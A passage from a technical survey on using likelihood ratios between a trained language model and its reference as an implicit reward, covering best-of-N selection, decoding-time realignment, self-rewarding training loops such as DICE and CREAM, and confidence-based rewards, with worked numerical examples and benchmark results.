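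Oh and colleagues therefore also fixed one combination for all best-of-8 settings and one for all failure predictions. In best-of-8, the ratio's average rank among eight methods worsened from 1.50 to 2.44 but was still the best. In failure prediction, it worsened from 1.62 to 3.75, behind Sonnet at 2.00 and slightly ahead of ThinkPRM-14B at 4.12. A method ranked at random would average 4.5.

Even this check favors the method, because the paper chose its fixed rules by their average rank on the same test settings. The paper also describes the best-of-8 rule inconsistently. In the text, the rule averages the tokens in each step and takes the highest average, but in the caption it takes the last token of the last step. A developer copying the method should choose the rule on separate tasks with known outcomes.

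The ratio also did better on average than simpler scores that need only one of the two models. This comparison is fairer because each score used whichever of the same 25 rules worked best for it. Over the eight combinations of model and domain, the ratio's best AUROC averaged 0.732, against 0.679 for the policy's log-probability alone and 0.695 for the reference policy's. The main text gives the same average ranks as this comparison but attributes them to the airline tasks alone.

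Comparing the two models improved predictions of failure by only about 0.04 to 0.05. The reference policy's probability alone predicted failure slightly better than the policy's, even though the reference for most of the models was a base model that had not been post-trained. Much of the ability to predict failure therefore did not depend on measuring what training had changed.

In one example, an airline agent correctly refused to cancel a booking. Its tool calls scored low on the policy's own probability, probably because their strings are rarer than ordinary prose. But their ratio scores were positive, because the strings were even less likely under the reference policy.

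### Imperfect policies and substitute references

The proof that the ratio equals an advantage requires an optimal policy. Oh and colleagues assume that released models are close to optimal, and they admit that this assumption is hardly falsifiable when developers don't publish their training details.

Researchers can test part of the assumption when they train the model themselves. Because an optimal policy shifts probability towards more valuable actions, its actions must be at least as good on average as the reference policy's in every state. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, put it and the original model in the same states, and sampled 16 actions from each. The trained model's actions were better in only 46.8% of states in a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a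 small grid game.

These results count against treating each step's ratio as an exact advantage, though the test doesn't quite match the theory. In FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues scored each action as if perfect play would follow, but an agent that expects to make mistakes may sensibly choose a different action. They also found that in about two thirds of states, the trained model did better when they first inserted an error, which suggests that training mostly taught it to recover from errors.

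They also summed the log-ratio over complete runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The sum reached about 228 for successful runs by the trained model and about 26 for successful runs by the original model. Since all of these runs succeeded, the gap mostly reflects which model wrote them. If a developer pooled runs from several models and picked the one with the highest sum, the trained model's runs would have a large advantage.

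When training without a KL penalty, Oh and colleagues rely on clipping to keep the policy near the reference. But clipping limits only individual updates, and ten successive increases of 20% multiply a probability by 6.2. Even if every probability stayed within 20% of its reference value, the optimal policy would raise the better tokens to 1.2 times their reference probability and lower the others to 0.8 times. Nearly all log-ratios would then be +0.18 or −0.22, which would distinguish good actions from bad ones but not slight improvements from decisive ones.

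The reference policy is often a substitute too. Developers rarely release the checkpoint that reinforcement learning started from, so Oh and colleagues mostly used the base model, which is several training stages older. To measure how much worse this substitute performs, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two puzzle games, where they knew the true starting point. They then picked one of 128 runs for each of 64 new puzzles, using scores averaged over tokens and steps.

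In Sokoban, where moves are deterministic, the true reference led to a successful run for every puzzle. Using the base model, Qwen2.5-3B, as the reference improved on random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. A third reference, made by averaging the weights of the base and final models, recovered about 60% of the difference.

In FrozenLake, the intended move works only 80% of the time. All three references improved results by a similar amount, but all stayed far below perfect selection. The theory predicts this, because even with the right reference, the ratio can't separate lucky runs from unlucky ones.

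On the airline tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, however, simple averages of the two sets of weights mostly made failure prediction worse, while TIES, a merging method that handles conflicting changes, mostly improved it. Oh and colleagues suggest using a reference at a moderate distance from the policy, because the ratio contains little signal when the two are too close, and general differences in style obscure differences in quality when they are too far apart.

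### A strong model over a weak one

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, judge which of two answers is better by dividing the probability a stronger model gives each answer by the probability a weaker model of the same family gives it. This ratio is not tied to a particular training run. Across 221 pairs of Mistral and Llama models, the method tended to be more accurate on RewardBench when the two models' scores on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, were further apart. When the scores were nearly equal, accuracy was about 50%.

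The study probably contains less independent evidence than its number of pairs implies. It has 100 Llama pairs and 121 Mistral pairs, which suggests that it paired each of 10 Llama models and 11 Mistral models with every model in the same family, including itself, in both orders. Swapping the two models reverses every verdict, so an accuracy of 70% becomes 30% and adds a second point to the trend without adding information. Pairing a model with itself adds no information either, because every answer scores zero.

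Xu and colleagues also found that the true reference was not always the best choice. For models trained by several rounds of DPO, each starting from the previous round's model, dividing by the original base model consistently gave better scores than dividing by the previous round's model. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the log-ratio over three rounds is the sum of the single-round log-ratios. Using the base model as reference therefore combines what all the rounds taught and partly averages out random errors from single rounds.

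Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO had just one round of DPO, and its ratio worked better with the true reference, the model it was trained from, than with the base model. Xu and colleagues got 77.2 on RewardBench with the true reference and 71.9 with the base model. Most of the difference came from safety, where the scores were 82.4 and 62.8. When they prompted the same DPO model to judge the answers in words, it scored 50.0, which is no better than guessing.

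They raised the ratio's score to 82.6 by adding instructions, such as guidelines on harmful requests, to the prompt for both models. Another model chose which set of instructions to add. Scores improved in safety and in maths and code, but accuracy on difficult chat pairs fell from 60.5 to 56.8.

### Adjusting the next token

Instead of waiting for finished answers, a developer can use the ratio to change what the model writes. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the reference policy and multiply each answer's probability by the ratio raised to a power λ:

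π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^λ

The sign ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to sum to one. A weight of 0 gives the reference policy, 1 gives the trained policy, and values in between blend the two. A weight above 1 pushes further in the direction of training. If the trained policy is optimal for some reward with a KL penalty of β, then π_λ is optimal for the same reward with a penalty of β/λ, so doubling λ halves the penalty.

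A larger weight changes the three-answer example as follows:

| Weight λ | A (correct) | B (plausible, wrong) | C (poor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 46% | 49% | 5% |
| 5 | 28% | 71% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 9% | 91% | under 0.01% |

The weight amplifies everything training changed. It nearly eliminates the poor answer, which training had rightly made less likely, but it also makes B the most common answer when it is 2 or more.

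Nobody can rescale over all possible answers, so in practice the method works one token at a time. Both models produce raw scores (logits) for the next token, and the sampler draws from

softmax[λ · (policy's logits) + (1 − λ) · (reference policy's logits)]

where softmax turns raw scores into probabilities. This is an approximation, because it rescales at each token without looking at the continuations that the token makes possible.

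Liu, Guo and colleagues illustrate the effect by asking Zephyr-7B for help making a fake credit card. The model gave instructions at a weight of 0 and warned against the idea at 1. It still refused at 10, but its words ran together and the text began to lose coherence. They recommend the method mainly for finding a good penalty before retraining, since running two models doubles the time and memory per token. Later work tries to avoid this overhead. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to imitate the weighted mixture.

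The ratio can also come from smaller models than the one it steers. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) samples several short continuations from a large model, scores each text so far by the log-ratio of a small tuned model to its untuned version, keeps the best few and repeats. For an optimal policy, the log-ratio of an unfinished answer measures how much the text so far has raised the expected final reward, so it is reasonable to drop low-scoring texts early. If each continuation is a whole answer, the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-N. The small models need only the text, so the large model can have a different vocabulary or be available only through a paid service.

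On AlpacaEval 2, guidance from 7-billion-parameter models raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's from 16.0% to 20.1%. The small models won only about 10% on their own. A weak model's ratio can therefore improve a stronger model's answers, at least as judged by GPT-4. One of the guides, Zephyr-7B-beta, was trained on GPT-4's preferences, so part of the gain may come from matching those preferences more closely.

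Zhou, Liu and colleagues warn that shorter chunks and more candidates can make the search over-optimise the score. Sampling from the large model limits this, since the search can only choose among texts that the large model would plausibly write. A decoder that only maximises a reward has no such limit, and *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that it can produce unnatural text that scores well.

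### The errors that selection finds

Picking the highest-scoring of many answers favours overrated answers as well as good ones. In the three-answer example, where the wrong answer B has the highest log-ratio reward, best-of-8 returns B 98% of the time. The correct answer's share falls from 50% to under 2%.

Rarer errors are harder to notice. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers contain a flaw that makes the ratio score them above all the others, and the ratio otherwise works well. Only about 4% of random pairs include one flawed answer and one sound one, so the flaw would barely lower measured ranking accuracy. But best-of-8 would return a flawed answer 15% of the time, and best-of-128 would do so 92% of the time.

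Without such a blind spot, picking from more samples keeps improving the chosen output, though its quality rises less than its score. If quality and errors follow independent normal distributions and the scorer ranks 70% of random pairs correctly, only about a third of the winner's lead in score reflects better quality, and the rest is error in its favour. A developer who treats the winning score as an estimate of quality will therefore overestimate it, and will learn more from checking a sample of the winners than from checking random outputs.

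The perfect Sokoban result shows that picking from 128 runs can be safe when the game is predictable and the reference is the true one. With released agents, Oh and colleagues picked from at most eight runs.

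## Training a model on its own ratios

A self-training loop uses the log-ratio reward to update the model's weights, not just to select outputs. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, the log-ratio reward identifies a good one and a bad one, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs as if a labeller had judged them. The updated policy then starts another round. After the first DPO run, the loop needs no outside judge, which makes it cheap, but it is unclear what a policy can learn from labels that come from its own probabilities.

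### What exact training would do

Suppose each round finds the policy that exactly maximises the log-ratio reward minus the KL penalty. Both the reward and the penalty compare the policy with an earlier model, and the outcome depends on which model the developer uses for each.

If both use the original reference policy and the same β, the optimal policy is

π_ref(y|x) · exp(log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]) = π(y|x)

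This is the current policy, so the round changes nothing, as Chen, Liu and colleagues point out. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *CREAM* that when a new model is fitted to the old one's rewards, a copy of the old model already fits them perfectly.

Real loops usually move at least one of the references. In DICE, the loop that Chen, Liu and colleagues built, both move. The reward compares the current policy π_t with the policy from the round before, and the penalty starts from the current policy, so

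π_{t+1} ∝ π_t · (π_t/π_{t−1})

Each round multiplies the policy by the same ratio again. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the log-ratio against the original reference therefore grows linearly, to two, three and four times its first value. If the reward keeps the original reference and only the penalty's reference moves, then

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t · (π_t/π_ref)

and the log-ratio doubles each round. Raising the weight on the ratio at decoding time gives the same policies, but a training loop writes them into the weights.

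In the three-answer example, where A is correct and B is plausible but wrong, exact training gives these probabilities for A and B:

| Round | Both references stay fixed | Both references move | Only the penalty's reference moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.46 and 0.49 | 0.46 and 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.58 | 0.34 and 0.65 |
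| 3 | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.34 and 0.65 | 0.14 and 0.86 |

Each round only multiplies the log-ratios by a positive number and adds a constant, so the ranking of the answers by log-ratio reward never changes, and B stays first throughout. But training shifts the policy toward higher-ranked answers, and after one round with a moving reference, its most common answer is wrong.

The same arithmetic helps when the ranking is right. If the first DPO run had produced probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from the same reference, A would have the highest ratio. Two rounds with both references moving would raise its probability to 0.67 and then 0.73. The gain can be larger when the policy ranks answers well but still writes poor ones. In an earlier example, training raised a good answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowered a bad one's from 0.6 to 0.5. Two exact rounds would bring them to 0.55 and 0.24.

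Rare flaws grow in the same way. Suppose the first DPO run raised a flawed kind of answer from 1% to 2% of the output and lowered everything else slightly. With both references moving, three more rounds would raise it to 4%, then 8%, then 14%. If only the penalty's reference moved, it would rise to 4%, then 14%, then 74%.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related loop whose reward is the log of the policy's own probability. This is equivalent to a log-ratio against a reference that gives every answer the same probability. Exact training on this reward raises each answer's probability to a power above 1, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Because A starts as the most common answer, a power of 2 per round would raise its probability from 0.50 to 0.60 after one round and 0.71 after two.

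Fu and colleagues prove that one round of training on limited data can fail badly if the starting model is unsure. They measure this by averaging 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. The result is often very large for long answers. If the likeliest token never has a probability above 0.9 over 100 tokens, it is more than 37,000. Over many rounds, this number's influence shrinks exponentially, which they offer as the reason self-rewarding works. But they define failure as giving the model's own top answer a probability of at most one half. The theorem doesn't require that answer to be correct, so a model that confidently repeats a mistake counts as a success.

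### What real training can add

Real training loops don't follow these formulas exactly, partly because of how they turn the reward into a training signal. DPO uses only which of two answers is better, so a near tie produces the same label as a clear win. How far the policy then moves depends on β, the learning rate and the number of training steps.

Fresh samples are one likely source of improvement. The first DPO run usually trains on answers that other models wrote. If the policy has a bad habit that never appears in those answers, DPO can bring its loss close to zero without making the habit less likely, as Chen and colleagues show with a short calculation. Sampling from the policy brings the habit into the training data, but the ratio still has to rank answers with the habit low. If it ranks them high, training on fresh samples will strengthen the habit.

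Another source is generalisation across prompts. DPO on thousands of prompts may teach the network a general pattern, such as answering the question before adding background, that shows up in its ratios on a new prompt before it has much effect on what the policy writes there. Another round of training can then bring the policy's outputs closer to what its ratios favour. The good answer that rose from 0.2 to 0.55 is an example. This kind of improvement depends on the ranking being right more often than wrong.

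Developers can also add information that the ratio lacks, by correcting for length or mixing in preference pairs from the original dataset. Because this information comes from outside the loop, an experiment that uses it has to separate its contribution from the ratio's.

### DICE, round by round

DICE uses both corrections. Chen, Liu and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B-beta and from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each of which had already been through DPO on UltraFeedback. A round has five steps:

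1. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. The log-ratio reward scores them, comparing the current policy with the model that it started from in the previous DPO run.
3. The scorer subtracts a penalty for every character. A search sets the penalty so that the best and worst answers have about the same average length, which removes the gap of 1,031 characters that the plain score leaves.
4. The best and worst answers to each prompt form a new pair, and some of the original UltraFeedback pairs join them. The team calls this mixing experience replay.
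5. DPO trains the policy on about 9,600 pairs, with the current policy as the reference.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons the policy won against fixed opponents, after a statistical correction for length. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval 2, and Mistral Large judged Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems.

| | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
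|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.7 | 10.2 | 18.2 | 22.3 |
| Round 1 | 19.0 | 18.2 | 25.1 | 33.5 |
| Round 2 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.6 | 39.1 |
| Round 3 | 14.0 | not tested | 20.6 | not tested |

The first two rounds brought large gains on both tests. Chen and colleagues chose their settings by AlpacaEval 2 score, which inflates those results, but the gains on Arena-Hard, for which they did no further tuning, were as large or larger. Extra training alone explains little of the improvement. When they continued DPO on the old pairs, Zephyr reached 13.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and then fell to 5.0, and Llama 3 reached 21.0. Training on labels from prompting the policy to judge its own answers brought Zephyr to at most 15.4 and Llama 3 to at most 21.8.

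The ablations are less flattering to the ratio. They cover Zephyr's first round, with the average answer length in characters in brackets.

| Length penalty | New pairs only | Half new pairs, half old |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 (2,570) | 15.9 (2,600) |
| Chosen by the search | 18.9 (2,109) | 19.0 (1,848) |
| Twice as strong | 14.4 (876) | 14.9 (1,185) |

The plain log-ratio reward, with no length penalty and no old pairs, improved the length-corrected win rate by only 0.6 points. The raw win rate rose from 10.7 to 15.4 in the same run, which would have suggested a much larger improvement. The uncorrected labels apparently taught the policy mostly to write more. Adding the length penalty improved the length-corrected win rate by a further 5.6 points. The penalty can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one of the same length, so the ratio must have contained useful information about quality.

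Correcting the training data also worked better than correcting the loss. When Chen and colleagues added a length term to DPO instead of correcting the pairs, Zephyr reached 16.3 at best.

Replaying the old pairs mattered less. Over two rounds, it raised Zephyr's best result from 18.9 to 20.7 when half the data was old, but a quarter gave 17.9 and three quarters gave 16.9. This uneven pattern suggests that a difference of a point or two may be noise. For Llama 3, the best share of old data was a tenth, which scored 27.6 compared with 26.9 for none, and larger shares did worse. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a stronger model writes better new answers, so it needs the old ones less. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so replay here reuses GPT-4's judgements rather than people's.

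The team also tried using the log-ratio reward directly as the score in PPO, instead of using it to label pairs for DPO. Zephyr's length-corrected win rate rose from 12.7 to 13.3, but its raw win rate fell from 10.7 to 8.6. They did little tuning, so this is weak evidence that the ratio works better for labelling pairs than as a reward to maximise.

By the third round, both models had lost most of their gains. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts caused this, and they report that other self-rewarding methods also stop improving at about this point. The changing reference model may also contribute. In the third round, the score compares two models that differ only by the second round of training, so it leaves out the change made by the first DPO run. The second round still included old pairs that reflected GPT-4's preferences, but they made up half of Zephyr's data and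 only a tenth of Llama 3's. Exact training would preserve the ranking from round to round, but real training adds new errors each time. Xu and colleagues found that models trained with several rounds of DPO gave better scores when the reference was the original base model.

### Why the answers get longer

The length bias follows from the same identity as the policy's bias toward its own answers. At each position in an answer, the log-ratio averaged over the policy's possible next tokens is a KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is never negative. Each extra token the policy writes therefore cannot lower the expected score, and longer answers tend to score higher, even if the original labels showed no preference for length. The loop then trains the policy on these longer answers and samples new ones from the result.

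In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used the log-ratio as a reward for each token. The model's answers kept getting longer, and their quality declined. They found that nearly every token received a reward of zero or more, while the token that ends the answer received no special reward. Giving the whole sum as a single reward at the end of the answer stopped the answers from getting longer.

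This repair is puzzling because the two schemes give any finished answer the same total reward. Zhang and colleagues ran PPO without discounting later rewards, so the schemes also have the same optimal policy. The difference must come from how PPO learns from early and late rewards over a short run. Longer training could bring the problem back, and a length penalty addresses it more directly.

Prompted judges are also biased toward longer answers. Zhou, Guo and colleagues ran a loop in which Mistral-7B-Instruct scored its own answers in words. Over three rounds, the average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters and the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16.1% to 28.4%. Almost all of that gain came from length, since the length-corrected rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round and then fell back to 24.0%.

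### The ratio against other labellers

Two teams ran the same kind of loop with different sources of labels. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, both as a DPO policy and as an explicit reward model, and then used each to label new answers to a different set of prompts. After DPO, the policy had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with labels from the DPO policy's likelihood ratio.

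This gain is smaller than DICE's, perhaps because Gemma 2B is a weaker model, its new prompts differed from those in the DPO data, or Lin and colleagues describe no length correction. The new prompts may matter because Lin and colleagues found that the ratio loses more accuracy than the explicit model on unfamiliar data. DICE used only prompts from its original dataset, where the ratio should be most accurate.

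Zhou and colleagues compared four sources of labels on Mistral-7B, with 4,000 prompts per round. The external judge was Skywork-Reward, a strong explicit reward model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Change in average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's prompted verdicts | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% | 965 to 1,192 |
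| Log-ratio reward | 10.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.2% | 952 to 1,390 |
| Skywork-Reward | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 945 to 1,291 |
| Consistency filter | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% | 953 to 1,941 |

The log-ratio reward worked nearly as well as the external model here. Training on the prompted verdicts, which were barely better than guesses, produced no net improvement. Unlike DICE, the ratio loop was still improving in its third round, but it had started from a weaker model with more room to improve.

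The consistency filter is the team's own method. At every training step, the log-ratio reward and the policy's prompted verdict each label a pair of answers. One term in the loss pushes the two labels towards agreement, and DPO trains only on pairs where they already agree. The labels come from the current model, so they stay up to date as it changes during the round. Discarding disagreements should make the labels more accurate when the two scorers make different mistakes. The filtered loop gained 14 points, compared with 6 for the external reward model.

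It is hard to tell which part of the method produced the gains. Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round with one component missing each time, and every version still scored between 22.4% and 23.8%. But each run started from a second-round model trained with the complete method, so the results don't show what each part contributed in the first two rounds. The answers also doubled in length. The win rate corrects for length, and the method added a length penalty in the third round, but the correction may not remove the whole advantage of answers that are so much longer.

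The model also improved only at conversation. Its accuracy stayed at about 36.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and at about 60% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a low learning rate and to training prompts that had little to do with either test. The other three loops didn't noticeably improve these scores either, so the result isn't evidence against self-made labels in particular.

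### Freezing the scorer

A developer can avoid some of the accumulated error by computing the ratio from two fixed models. Self-Rewarding PPO does this with a model that was not trained on preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate a collection of good answers. They then ran PPO on new prompts. The reward was the log of the ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability for an answer to the pretrained model's.

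The exact optimum is again a stronger version of the same change. The training used KL penalties of 0.2 or 0.5. If PPO measures the penalty from the fine-tuned model, the optimal policy raises the ratio to the power 6 or 3, compared with 1 for the fine-tuned model. Training probably stopped well short of this optimum, because the learning rate was tiny and the run made two or three passes over the prompts.

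Training on its own ratios raised Mistral-7B's average over four benchmarks from 30.0 to 32.4. Four more epochs of imitation lowered it to 24.2. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, Llama 3 8B rose from 28.4% to 41.5%, while PPO with a separately trained reward model reached 31.1%. But when Llama 3 wrote out its reasoning on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 25.7% to 18.3%.

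One result does not fit the idea that PPO pushes the model further in the same direction as fine-tuning. In a variant of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues added 9,000 GPT-4 answers to the fine-tuning data, and Mistral-7B then scored 35.2% on GSM8K, below the pretrained model's 37.3%. A further push in that direction should have lowered the score again, but PPO raised it to 41.4%. Sampling fresh answers may have undone some overfitting, or the policy may just have concentrated its probability on fewer tokens. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

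Zhang and colleagues add that the quality of the imitation stage limits the quality of the reward. Poor examples, overfitting or a small base model all make the reward less reliable on new prompts.

A frozen ratio can work better when its training signal was sound. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, start from on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and learns to match a teacher's probability for each token. The student minimises KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the teacher. Adding and subtracting the log-probability of any third model π_ref turns this into maximising

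E[log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

so ordinary distillation is reinforcement learning on a log-ratio reward with β = 1. Yang, Liu and colleagues multiply the reward by a weight λ, and the optimum becomes

log π(y|x) = log π*(y|x) + (λ − 1) · log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + a constant for the prompt

Weighting the ratio at decoding time gives the same policies, with the teacher as the trained policy. A weight of 1 gives the teacher itself for any π_ref, and a weight above 1 gives a student that amplifies the teacher's differences from π_ref.

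They tested this on a 4-billion-parameter student, using teachers they had made by training the same model with reinforcement learning on maths and on code. With a weight above 1, a single student outperformed every specialist teacher, averaged over four maths and three coding benchmarks. None of the other methods they compared produced such a student. A weight above 1 would enlarge a bad change as readily as a good one. Here the change was mostly good, as in the example where A rises to 0.73, because programs could check the answers in these subjects.

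The choice of reference matters once the weight differs from 1. In another experiment, the teacher was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and the student was much smaller. Using the teacher's own earlier checkpoint as the reference worked better than using the student's, presumably because the student's checkpoint adds differences between the two models that are unrelated to the teacher's training. The teacher only supplied the score. The policies that learned from a ratio had at most 8 billion parameters, so how such training works at the scale of leading models is still unknown.

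### Checking one round against the next

CREAM keeps the loop but tries to learn less from doubtful labels. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, and two scorers rank them, one based on the current policy and one on the policy from the round before. Both divide by the original model. Wang, He and colleagues measure how well the two rankings agree and convert the result into a consistency rate C, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for opposite ones. The loss is then

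C · (DPO loss with the labels as given) + (1 − C) · (DPO loss with the labels reversed)

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the Bradley–Terry probability of the label is C. This limits the gap in log-ratio reward between the two answers. At C = 0.92, the gap stops growing at 2.4, whereas ordinary DPO would widen it without limit.

Wang and colleagues tested the loop on five benchmarks of science, common-sense and maths questions. All the questions have known answers, so no model judged the outputs. Most of the loop's 21,000 training prompts came from the training sets of these benchmarks, and the rest from Open Assistant, a general chat dataset. The table gives average accuracy for Llama 3.

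| Round | Plain loop | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

The plain loop is the clearest case of a model getting worse when trained on its own ratios. Its accuracy rose slightly at first, then fell at an increasing rate and ended almost 12 points below where it started. The loop always scored answers against the original model, so keeping the reference fixed doesn't prevent the decline.

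Wang and colleagues also prove that the plain loop converges. Each round picks the labels that minimise the DPO loss for the current policy, then the policy that minimises the loss for those labels, so the loss cannot rise. But the labels that minimise the loss are the ones that match the policy's current ranking of the answers, so a falling loss doesn't show that the answers are improving. The proof also treats the sampled answers as fixed when it compares losses between rounds, but the loop draws new ones each time.

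Part of CREAM's benefit may come from learning more slowly. Multiplying the ordinary DPO loss by 0.25 gave 81.3% after two rounds, compared with 80.7% for the plain loop and 83.4% for CREAM.

Wang and colleagues report an average consistency rate between the first two models of 0.73 in one comparison and 0.39 in another. They consider 0.39 acceptable, but at any value below 0.5 the reversed labels carry more weight than the original ones. If training used 0.39, the first round pushed the policy against the ratio's ranking, and accuracy still rose by more than it did in the plain loop. That would cast doubt on the idea that the ratio's labels were responsible for the gain.

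Llama 2, a weaker model, gained much less from the loop. It started at 49.4%, fell to 40.1% after two plain rounds and reached 50.5% with CREAM. It reached 59.4% when the labels came from an external reward model and the benchmarks' own answers. Llama 3 was better at judging itself and benefited less from these outside labels. It reached at most 83.1% with them, slightly less than with CREAM, which used none.

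Checking consistency between rounds can detect noise, since two models that rank a pair differently probably have little basis for either order, but it can't detect an error that both models share. In the three-answer example, exact training leaves the ranking the same in every round, so C equals 1, and CREAM gives the reversed labels no weight and trains on B as the best answer. A developer needs some answers scored by an outside judge to notice that error, or to know that DICE should stop after its second round.

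## Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Most of the loops in the previous section compare the policy with another trained model. A confidence reward needs no other model and scores an answer by how sure the policy is of it. A developer can therefore apply it to a model fresh from pretraining, using questions without answers or preference pairs. In 2025, two papers reported large gains in maths from fewer than 120 training steps of this kind. A broader study in March 2026 found that the gains usually disappear with longer training.

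### Comparing the policy with a uniform distribution

Let p be the policy's probabilities for the next token, V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and U the uniform distribution, which gives every token a probability of 1/V. The self-certainty reward is the average, over all positions in the answer, of

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) · Σ log(V · p_j)

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use self-certainty as the only reward in a method called Intuitor. The formula still averages a log-ratio between two distributions, but it replaces the reference policy with a uniform distribution, which contains no information about language or the prompt.

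The average also gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so the score depends heavily on how little probability the policy gives to unlikely tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If the policy gives one of them 90% and splits the rest evenly, self-certainty is 1.19. If it gives two tokens 50% and 49% and the others 0.5% each, self-certainty rises to 1.61, even though the top two tokens are almost equally likely. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, rates the policy as more certain in the first case.

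He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare self-certainty with four other rewards.

| Reward | Score for an answer y |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | KL(U ‖ p), averaged over the answer's positions |
| Token entropy | Minus the entropy of p, averaged over the answer's positions |
| Average log-probability | log π(y) divided by the number of tokens |
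| Probability | π(y) |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among several samples, otherwise 0 |

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses the token-entropy reward. The majority-vote reward needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, while the other rewards work on any text.

### Sharpening

The mathematics is simplest when the reward is log π(y|x) and the KL penalty compares the new policy with the current one, as in the loop that Fu and colleagues study. The optimal policy is then

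π_new(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp(log π(y|x)/β) = π(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls this sharpening. Suppose β is 1, so that each round squares the probabilities, and a prompt has one correct and one wrong answer. If the policy gives the correct answer with probability 0.6, one round raises this to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69, and a second raises it to 0.84. If the probability starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.31 and then to 0.16.

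Exact training therefore raises accuracy on prompts where the favoured answer is already right and lowers it on the others. If the favoured answer is right on 70% of prompts and the policy always splits its probability 60 to 40 between two answers, accuracy starts at 54% and approaches 70%. By then, the policy has almost no chance of answering the remaining 30% correctly.

With three answers, the correct one can gain probability at first and lose it later. Suppose it has a probability of 0.40, and two wrong answers have 0.45 and 0.15. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 cuts the weakest answer to 0.06 and raises the correct one to 0.42. Repeating this twice more shifts probability to the leading wrong answer, and the correct one falls to 0.38 and then 0.28.

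The choice of reward also affects which answer training favours. Suppose the policy can write the correct answer in three ways, each with probability 0.2, and a wrong answer in one way, with probability 0.4. Squaring these probabilities and renormalising lowers the correct answer's total from 0.6 to 0.43. A majority vote counts answers regardless of wording, so it favours the correct answer, and exact training on that vote with β = 1 would raise the correct answer's total from 0.6 to 0.80.

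### Gains from short runs

Zhao and colleagues trained on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average. The table gives accuracy on MATH test problems, with ordinary training on the correct answers for comparison.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on self-certainty |
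|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0% | 56.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4% | 75.8% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6% | 49.4% | 47.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2% | 37.4% | 37.2% |

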